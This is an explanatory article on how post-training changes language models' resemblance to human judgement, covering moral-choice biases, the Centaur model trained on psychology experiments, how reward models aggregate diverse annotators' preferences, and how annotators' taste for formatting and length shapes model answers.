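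A higher score isn't necessarily a closer match, because the study didn't measure people on the same scale. The score also counts only the model's chosen answer. If making an option certain raised the model's probability of choosing it from 45% to 55% on every question, its choice would flip every time and the score would be 1, even though the probability rose by only ten percentage points. An overconfident model can therefore look far more biased than the people it resembles.

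Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that pretraining shaped models' biases more than instruction data did. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeated the training with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases. The results grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. The direction in which fine-tuning changed a bias also depended on the model. After its original fine-tuning, T5 had a stronger certainty effect, while OLMo's went from 0.00 to −0.13, the opposite of the human tendency. The experiments did not test preference training separately.

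Moral decisions are a clearer case of models moving away from people, because researchers put the same questions to both. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 with American participants. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so their advice about leaving a meeting to help a roommate could change depending on whether they were asked about leaving or staying.

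404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. When the choice was between self-interest and helping others, people chose to help about half the time, whether or not helping required them to act. The models helped about half the time when helping required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

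To look for the cause, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chat version strongly showed both biases, towards inaction and towards "no", while the base version and Centaur, a version trained on psychology experiments, did not. People often prefer inaction too, so lacking that bias doesn't necessarily make a model more like them. The bias towards "no" is better evidence that the chat version resembles people less, because people showed little of it. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as its company and users wanted had induced the biases. That fits the results, but the comparison covers only one base model and can't separate the effects of annotators' preferences, example answers and safety training.

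### Why some tests favour assistants

These results differ from the more positive studies partly because the tests differ in whether a model has to work out what kind of answer is expected. In the similarity test on which instruction-tuned models did well, each question stood alone, and a base model could fail by misunderstanding it. A Psych-201 transcript contains earlier responses that show what an answer looks like. Shapira and colleagues also gave models guidance by ending each prompt with the start of a structured answer to complete. When they used looser endings, the total probability base models gave to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. Post-training helps a model give an answer at all, which can outweigh a small loss in how human the answer is.

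The effect of instruction tuning also depends on how much people disagree. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models reproduce the spread of human answers, compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means the answers are evenly spread. For a question with two options, this is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Instruction tuning tends to hurt on more evenly divided questions, such as a 70/30 split, which has an entropy of 0.88.

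The choice of measure can reverse a result. Post-trained models did better on lotteries by correlation, but Binz and colleagues found that they did worse by log-likelihood in every type of experiment, including risky choices. Suppose 55%, 70% and 85% of people choose the first lottery in three different problems, and a model predicts 80%, 95% and 99%. Its correlation with people's choices is 0.95 because it ranks the problems correctly, but its average log loss is 0.83, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% every time. The two studies also used different lottery experiments, so the measure may be only part of the explanation.

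Some older positive findings may also reflect the models available at the time. The grammar study that found an RLHF model more human-like used GPT-3 models, and the loss in Psych-201 was still close to zero for Qwen2. Binz and colleagues add that early language models showed human-like biases, which tended to give way to more rational behaviour as post-training became more extensive. But the age of the models can't explain every positive finding, because instruction-tuned versions of fairly recent models such as Gemma 3 also did better on object similarity.

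A base model may not always be the best available substitute for people. On *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks, leading commercial assistants did especially well at predicting individual responses. Their base versions aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether those would do even better.

### Which training step is responsible

The 2026 results are often read as evidence against human feedback, but both studies compared base models with finished assistants, so neither isolates it.

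Post-training for reasoning models may involve little human judgement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, and its last stage was reinforcement learning without the usual KL penalty. Either stage could make such a model less human-like.

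Studies of variety suggest that the training step that reduces it most may differ from model to model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many plausible ways OLMo 2 models had to continue a story. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this number by 42.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 14.9% in the 13-billion-parameter model, while DPO reduced it by 20.5% and 25.6% respectively. In the object-similarity test, DPO very slightly improved both models' match with people, so a training step can reduce the variety of a model's writing without making its similarity judgements less human.

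Testing models from separate training stages could settle much of this. Olmo 3's developers have released versions from after SFT and after DPO, and others trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Running Psych-201 and the multi-round games on all of them would show where the loss begins. To isolate the effect of human feedback, researchers would also need to compare two copies of the same supervised model, one trained on people's preferences and the other on a model's preferences about the same answers.

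## Training on what people do instead of what they approve

The assistants in those comparisons learned mostly from answers that people had judged to be good or that had passed a test. Other researchers have post-trained models on records of what people did, such as the keys they pressed in an experiment or the objects they judged to be alike. These models usually match people better than the models they started from, so post-training can make a model more human-like when the training data is human behaviour.

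### Fitting the split instead of raising the favourite

In the earlier example about leaving a party without saying goodbye, three-quarters of annotators preferred the answer that called it fine, but we can't infer from that how many of them do it. Suppose a survey finds that 40% slipped out of the last big party they went to. We can train a model on those records with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), except that each target is now what one person did, whether or not it was a good idea. As in the earlier 70/30 example, the average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the real share, here 40%.

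Preference training also begins by fitting the split in people's votes. But it then trains the language model to score highly, a step that training on behaviour doesn't have. In the earlier example, this step could turn 75% support for an answer into 98.8% of the model's answers.

The developers of Centaur, the best-known model of this kind, trained it with the log loss, which makes copying the proportions of human responses the best strategy. The New York Times (2025) wrote that they rewarded Centaur when it responded the way a human had. Taken literally, this means one point per match, which would teach a model to always give the more common response. In the party example, a model would average 0.6 points by never slipping out, but only 0.52 by copying the 40/60 split.

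Preference-training algorithms can also be used to train models to predict behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes two such projects. One used reinforcement learning to reward a model for accurately estimating the percentage of people who chose a gamble. If 71% chose it, an estimate of 95% scored 0.76 out of 1, before a small bonus for correct formatting. The other used DPO, with the chosen answer taken from a person who fitted a description and the rejected answer from a person with a different background in the same experiment. This predicted individual responses more accurately than SFT did.

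### Centaur and Psych-101

Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They trained it on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and the forerunner of Psych-201. In one experiment, people steered a spaceship in search of treasure, and in another they memorised lists of words. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the researchers processed all the data by hand so that a language model could read it.

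Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Training left the original weights fixed and adjusted only small matrices added to each layer, which took about five days on a single graphics processor. The loss counted only the tokens that recorded a person's response. The instructions and feedback in each transcript served as context, but Centaur was not trained to predict them.

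Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. On choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, Llama's average loss was 0.73, worse than the 0.69 from random guessing. Centaur's was 0.43, which is equivalent to raising the probability given to each person's actual choice from 48% to 65%. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, Llama's loss was 1.14, again worse than guessing, and Centaur's was 0.81.

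Centaur also beat nearly all the specialised models psychologists had built for particular tasks. On 34 tasks with a fixed set of options, it got 47% of the way from random guessing to perfect prediction on average, compared with 30% for the specialised models. One exception was a slot-machine task that tests how people explore, where the specialised model had a loss of 0.36 and Centaur 0.40 (lower is better). The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit the specialised models to each participant's earlier choices, whereas here the models were tested on people whose choices had not been used to fit them.

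When the developers replaced the task's spaceship with a flying carpet, Centaur kept using the same strategy, as people had. It also gave human-like answers to logical reasoning questions, which were not in its training data.

Binz and colleagues ran a broader test with the later Psych-201 collection. On experiments that Centaur had not trained on, they found an average improvement of d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models by an average of 0.11, although that figure covers the whole collection.

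A separate team has since repeated the training on fourteen smaller models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* reports that a model with only 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. The study also compared different kinds of post-training within a model family. The table shows the average loss on 46 Psych-101 tasks for 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family.

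| Model | Training after the base model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | none | 0.92 |
| Hermes | general assistant | 0.98 |
| Nemotron | reasoning | 1.43 |
| Be.FM | behavioural research, economic games and personality surveys | 0.99 |
| Llama-Centaur | Psych-101 | 0.64 |

Only the last model had been trained on these experiments, so its large advantage is unsurprising. On 18 new experiments, the gains were about a third as large. All eight Qwen and Llama models in the main comparison improved on their base versions, by roughly 0.08 to 0.12. But only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices did better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 without that training. For a new experiment, choosing a stronger base model can help as much as training a weaker one on human choices.

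### Did it learn the tasks or a shortcut?

Someone who has pressed the same key ten times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns in people's past choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when the researchers removed all information about the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models when the researchers removed people's past choices.

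Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks where it had done especially well. In one, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of key presses, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did on two of the four tasks. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to always output J, it still did so on all four.

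Liu and Ding take this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions, but the second test is weak evidence for that. The rest of the transcript still showed participants pressing other keys, so a good model of people should predict that they would keep ignoring the instruction. Developers want an assistant to obey instructions, but nobody trained Centaur to be one. Centaur also predicted people best when its input was intact, so it must have used some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

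*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* extended these tests to 27 experiments, using eight of its smaller models instead of Centaur. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When the researchers cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced the details of what people saw and were told with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing, and they did worse still when given little more than the past choices. This is good evidence that past choices are not enough on most tasks. The altered transcripts probably also misled the models, which had not been trained on any like them, because a model that only lacked information could still match random guessing by giving every option the same probability.

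Removing information from a model's input may reveal little about people. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated players who chose among four slot machines with drifting payouts. In one version, the players followed past rewards, apart from occasional random picks. Xie trained Llama 3.1 on their choices in the same way as Centaur, and it predicted new players' choices almost as well as the formula that had generated them, with a loss of 0.39 against 0.36. Xie then replaced each player's rewards in the input with another player's. The formula's loss rose by 2.07, but Llama's rose by only 0.19. Someone who saw only Llama's result might conclude that the players hardly cared about rewards, although rewards drove nearly all their choices. Llama's loss may have risen so little because a player's past choices already show which machine has been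 paying well.

### Predicting a player and playing like one

A model can predict people well and still behave unlike them when it acts alone. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that usually repeats the last choice. The rule predicts most of a person's choices because people switch only now and then. But when it plays by itself, it tends to stay with the same option even after that option stops giving rewards.

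They found a milder form of this problem in Centaur. In their first test, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated player's choices better than the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 did. But when the models made their own choices, Centaur adapted to the swap only weakly or, in some runs, not at all, while Llama behaved more like the simulated player. In a second task, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not show this pattern.

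The *Nature* team had found that Centaur, playing the spaceship game alone, developed the same search strategies as people, so the result seems to depend on the task. The training method probably explains the failures. In training, Centaur continued only real people's choices, so when it plays alone, an unusual choice early in a game could lead it into situations the transcripts rarely contain. Imitation-trained assistants have the same weakness. This weakness matters most to researchers who hope to test new experiments on simulated participants before paying real ones.

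### Prediction without explanation

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this explains anything. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks basic limits of the human mind and behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist, told The New York Times that Centaur's predictions reveal little about how the mind works because its developers built it without a theory of cognition.

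Binz agreed that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new ones. If Centaur predicts choices that a theory can't, those choices must contain some regularity that the theory misses. Accurate predictions are enough for this use, but the claim that Centaur thinks like a person would need evidence about how it makes those predictions, which a low loss doesn't provide.

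### Predicting how groups answer surveys

Researchers can use survey data to train a model on the proportion of people who give each answer. If 55% of a group support a policy, 30% oppose it and 15% are unsure, the training target is all three percentages. Suh and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs, each consisting of a group and its distribution of answers. Training reduced the gap between predicted and actual answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups that were not in the training data.

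This is consistent with the finding that describing a participant in the prompt hardly helps on Psych-201, because that test concerned individuals. A model can get a group's proportions right without knowing which member will give which answer. Survey answers record what people say, which may be closer to what they approve of than to what they do.

Training on one kind of human data can ruin predictions of another. Socrates, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 2.9 million responses to social science experiments. Its average loss on Psych-101 was 15.07, equivalent to giving people's actual responses a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Misjudging people is very unlikely to produce a loss that high, so the model had probably learned to predict answers in a different format.

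### Similarity judgements and image models

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues used human judgements to change how image models group objects. They did this because people organise concepts in levels, from fine distinctions between dog breeds to broad ones between animals and tools, but image models capture some of these levels poorly.

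They first trained a teacher model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, using the same object judgements that Studdiford compared language models with. They then used the teacher to adjust other image models. This let them apply the pattern in people's choices to far more images than people had judged, though any mistakes the teacher made could also spread to the other models.

The adjusted models matched people more closely on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of judgements at several levels of abstraction, and better reflected which comparisons people found uncertain. They also did better on several standard machine-learning tasks and handled images unlike those in their training data better. The closer match with people may have helped because human categories are useful for recognising new things. The study concerned image models, so it doesn't show that similar training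 would improve a chatbot.

### A good stand-in for people may be a poor assistant

A model that predicts people well should sometimes predict that they will say "seaplane" isn't a word, but an assistant asked whether it is a word should always answer yes. One model could do both only if it could infer from the prompt whether someone wanted a prediction or an answer.

Centaur's training did little to prepare it for an assistant's work. The loss covered responses such as key presses and ratings, so the model got no practice at explaining a diagnosis or fixing a program. The published tests measured how well it predicts or imitates participants, not whether people would like its answers. In the follow-up study, smaller models also got measurably worse at tasks far from the training data.

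Binz and colleagues call for post-training that preserves a base model's match with human behaviour while keeping assistants useful. They have not yet demonstrated such a method. Until someone does, developers can keep two versions of the same base model, one to answer questions and one to predict what people would do.

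## Whose judgements the model learns

Each preference label records one person's choice between particular answers under particular instructions, but the training data for a reward model usually leaves out who the person was and what the instructions were. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. A reward model gives each answer a single score, which has to blend the judgements of all the labellers, even if they judged by different standards.

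### People, instructions and questions

In published research, the people who give feedback are mostly crowdworkers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers, including 50 that used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all of the 50 used crowdworkers for training or testing. In at least 13, the authors did part of the work themselves, such as writing starter questions or judging results. Authors also influence the labels when they write the annotators' guidelines, even if they never judge an answer.

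The instructions given to annotators can greatly affect what a reward model learns. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked annotators to pick the more helpful answer in about half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4% and the combined model 25%. The combined model's scores reflected a compromise that no annotator had applied. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer.

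People's judgements also depend on how the question is asked. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had 13 people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and another 13 compare the same answers in pairs. The two methods gave the same verdict, either the same winner or a tie, for only 41% of 500 pairs. Chance would produce about 33%, given how often each method gave each verdict, so Cohen's κ is about 0.11. Most of the mismatches involved a tie under one method, and the methods picked opposite winners for just 14% of pairs. Some of the mismatch must also come from disagreement between the two groups of people. But GPT-3.5 did both tasks, and its ratings matched its comparisons only 42% of the time.

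The researchers had too few human labels to train on, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each picked the best of 64 answers from a small assistant, and people judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the assistant's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people rated answers separately, the gains were nearly equal, at 5.0 and 4.3 points respectively. Whether the researchers asked for ratings or comparisons therefore affected both which answers the reward model picked and how much better those answers appeared.

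### One score for a 60% group and a 40% group

Suppose people ask a chatbot what to cook for friends, and 60% of annotators eat meat while 40% are vegetarian. The meat eaters rank beef stew first, mushroom risotto second and lentil salad third. The vegetarians rank risotto first, salad second and stew third.

If annotators compare only stew with risotto, stew wins 60% of the votes and its reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A model that starts out suggesting both dishes equally often and trains at β = 10 then suggests stew 98% of the time, so the vegetarians almost never get a suggestion they can eat.

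Suppose we now add the salad, and annotators compare every pair equally often. The last column gives the rewards that best fit these votes, with the salad's reward set to 0.

| Suggestion | Votes against stew | Votes against risotto | Votes against salad | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef stew | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Mushroom risotto | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Lentil salad | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

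Including a third dish, which nobody ranks first, has moved the highest reward from stew to risotto, although most annotators still prefer stew to risotto. At β = 10, a model that started with the three suggestions equally likely would suggest risotto about 95% of the time.

The average in the table is the Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning always ranks answers by it when people differ in ways the data doesn't record. The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. Its lowest point is where, for every answer a,

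Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a beats b),

with both sums running over all the other answers b. The fitted rewards must therefore predict the right total share of votes for each answer, even if they get individual pairs wrong. In the example they predict that stew beats risotto 42% of the time, when it really wins 60%. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted total, the order of the rewards is the order of the Borda counts.

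The proof assumes that there are unlimited labels, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can fit any set of scores. In real datasets, some pairs are compared more often than others, so the Borda count is an idealised description of what a reward model learns from them.

Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the meat eaters claimed to prefer salad to risotto, risotto's average would fall to 40% and stew would win. Paid annotators rarely know enough about other people's votes to try this, but an organised group of users voting on a public website might.

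The votes also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-advice chatbot learns from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the poorer 20% of students and minus 1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. Including it has an average benefit of 1.2 points but loses the vote 80 to 20. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it favours people with the most extreme preferences.

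Borda counts are less of a problem when annotators disagree only because of random errors. If those errors are of the same kind on every answer, standard preference learning ranks the answers by average benefit.

### Whose views the models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. It scores how closely the probabilities a model assigns to the options match a group's answers. The score is 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of options and W is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares the original davinci with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003.

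| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Text-davinci-003 matched every one of these groups less well than davinci did, including liberals, although people often cite this study as evidence that feedback made models more liberal. The drop was smaller for liberals and high earners than for other groups. One reason for the poorer match is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, while real liberals disagree with each other. Describing a group in the prompt improved the match modestly, but the differences between groups remained.

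OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups similar to InstructGPT's annotators, who were mostly young and well educated. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the annotators behind OpenAI's commercial models are not publicly known. The choice of annotators also can't explain the whole pattern. InstructGPT had almost no annotators over 65, and the tuned models matched people of that age poorly, but so did the base models.

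In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested 21 newer models on open-ended everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or productivity tips. They scored the answers on two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. For comparison, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between answers written to reflect different values.

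People's preferences varied widely within each country. In English, all 21 models gave mostly secular answers that favoured self-expression, and the range of their answers covered the preferences of only 41% of the people. That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the main analysis leaves out the times when participants chose an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Those choices made up 61% of all choices in the United States and 35% in India, so many people were evidently content with a typical chatbot answer. When the researchers included these choices, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial minority in every country still leaned the other way.

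The spread of preferences was similar in all five countries, although the two scales separate countries well in the original survey. Nationality is therefore a poor predictor of which wedding toast someone would like.

### When the choice of raters changes the winner

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talking to 21 models about subjects they chose and rating the answers from 1 to 100. Participants also described their values and background, so researchers can link each rating to a profile. The dataset includes samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity, but its participants as a whole are disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

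The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, while Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. The groups also talked about different topics, which may explain some of these shifts.

The researchers then simulated small panels choosing a model. They repeatedly drew a group of people, found the model that group rated highest, and checked how much everyone else liked it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population rated poorly. Panels drawn from a single group, such as men, tended to leave people outside the group worse off. In the American sample, panels of 100 white people picked models that the whole population liked better, on average, than those picked by representative panels, but non-white participants were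 worse off.

Participants in the American sample rated the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others. The experiment involved choosing between finished models, so it doesn't measure what would happen if a new model were trained on each panel's ratings.

### Trained experts can disagree too

Even experts may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. After practising together with the rating scales for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

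The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for a single psychiatrist, and researchers usually consider values below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about ADHD.

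The psychiatrists agreed least on whether an answer was clear about the limits of AI. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for this, and explained in interviews that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy. The psychiatrists also had different priorities, and one said there was no objective test for a good response. One put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and one stressed the user's cultural background.

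Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds. But their figures may overstate the problem for preference training. The intraclass correlation they used falls when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the answers in the same order. Comparisons remove differences in strictness, so the three psychiatrists might agree more often on which of two answers is better, though the study didn't test this. It also included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated every answer once, so the study can't show whether their ratings would stay consistent from day to day.

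### Could working conditions change the labels?

An annotator's judgement might also change over the course of a job. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that annotators who work under sustained stress may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They include a plan for testing this but have no data yet.

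Their calculation shows why more labels wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting answer, however many labels the company collects, because averaging removes random errors but not a consistent shift. If training started from an even split and reached the ideal solution, the model would give the comforting answer 77% of the time at β = 10.

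Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the comforting style will be strongest in answers about distress, loneliness and loss, and close to normal in answers to neutral questions. Outsiders can check this on public models, but a company might deliberately train its model to be especially warm with distressed users, which would produce the same pattern. A more direct test would track whether individual annotators' choices change as they read more upsetting material, but only companies or their vendors have those records.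 Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and little of it covers people who compare chatbot answers.

### Recruiting more people and showing them better choices

The most obvious remedy is to ask a wider range of people. Zhang and colleagues did this for Community Alignment, a public dataset with annotators from the same five countries as their survey. They also provide a subset for each country, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

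| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |

Recruiting a wider range of annotators is not enough if the answers they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, annotators who wanted a religious one can't show that preference. When the researchers drew four answers at a time from existing models, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to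 60%.

Researchers tested the effect of varying the answers by training Llama models to favour each end of the two value scales. With ordinary sets of answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, roughly what chance would give. With deliberately varied sets, they won around 70% to 90% of the time. This shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test doesn't show whether real users would like the trained models more.

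Community Alignment uses this method for its first-turn answers and adds one ordinary Llama answer to each set. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how much they disagree.

The main objection to this remedy is that better data can still be combined into a single reward. Even with a perfectly representative sample of the meat eaters and vegetarians, everyone would get the same risotto or stew. More representative preferences also aren't necessarily wiser. Kirk and Whitefield's team point out that some participants want chatbots to seem human, despite evidence that this can harm people.

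### Separate rewards for groups or individuals

Training a separate reward model for each group would let the chatbot suggest stew to the meat eaters and risotto to the vegetarians. Developers could also give a single reward model information about each annotator so that it predicts what that person would choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite older work on subjective labelling tasks, in which models that kept individual annotators' perspectives could outperform models trained on the majority vote. These results are encouraging, but predicting labels is easier than training a chatbot that satisfies each user.

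The typical Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, far too few to train a reward model from scratch, so a personal model would have to rely heavily on data from people who seem similar. Zhang and colleagues found so much variation within countries that group averages may be a poor guide to an individual. The chatbot would also need information about its user, which raises privacy problems. Santurkar and colleagues worry that models tailored to a group's opinions could create echo chambers.

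### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

A reward model can also record that an answer divides people without knowing who is on which side. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this by replacing the single score with a range. In one version, the reward model learns a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and predicts

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. An answer that some annotators love and others hate gets a wide spread.

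On the pooled HH-RLHF data, the method attributed 53% of the variation in scores to the answers themselves, compared with 89% when it was trained only on helpfulness labels and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels. The lower figure indicated that something was missing from the pooled data. The researchers then scored each answer by the low end of its range, so that an answer had to satisfy both standards to do well. With a version that learned the whole shape of the range, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 13% of the trick prompts, down from 25% for the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell slightly, from 68% to 66%. The researchers tested only the reward model's scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

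Judging answers by the low end of the range works well when the people who object have spotted a real danger. But it penalises any answer that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs. Ratings of the Pell Grant information would vary widely and the low end would be poor, so the college-advice chatbot would be even more likely to leave it out.

Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before rating, and keeping separate ratings for each approach. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to the experts whose approach suits its callers. A general chatbot can't easily do this, because its next user could be idly curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. For the cases where experts disagree most, they recommend more cautious answers or review by a person. They haven't tested either proposal, and a cautious answer may be the wrong choice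 for someone who stops talking if the replies seem cold.

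## When annotators reward how an answer looks

Annotators can see at a glance how long an answer is, whether it has headings and how sure it sounds, but checking whether it is true may take half an hour. Good answers often do look good, so a busy annotator can reasonably judge by appearance. Training on those judgments, however, can teach a model to optimize for appearance. Recruiting more annotators doesn't remove this bias, because nearly all of them share it.

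### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and two answers give the same correct advice. One is a plain paragraph and the other has headings and bold type. If the formatted answer wins 55% of the votes, the reward model learns to score it higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. If a language model starts out using both formats equally often, training it on this reward at an optimisation strength of β = 10 would make it use headings and bold type 88% of the time.

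Length can have a larger effect, because an answer can always get longer. If the reward model adds 0.2 for every 100 words, 500 words of padding add 1.0, which cancels out an advantage in content that would have won 73% of annotators' votes.

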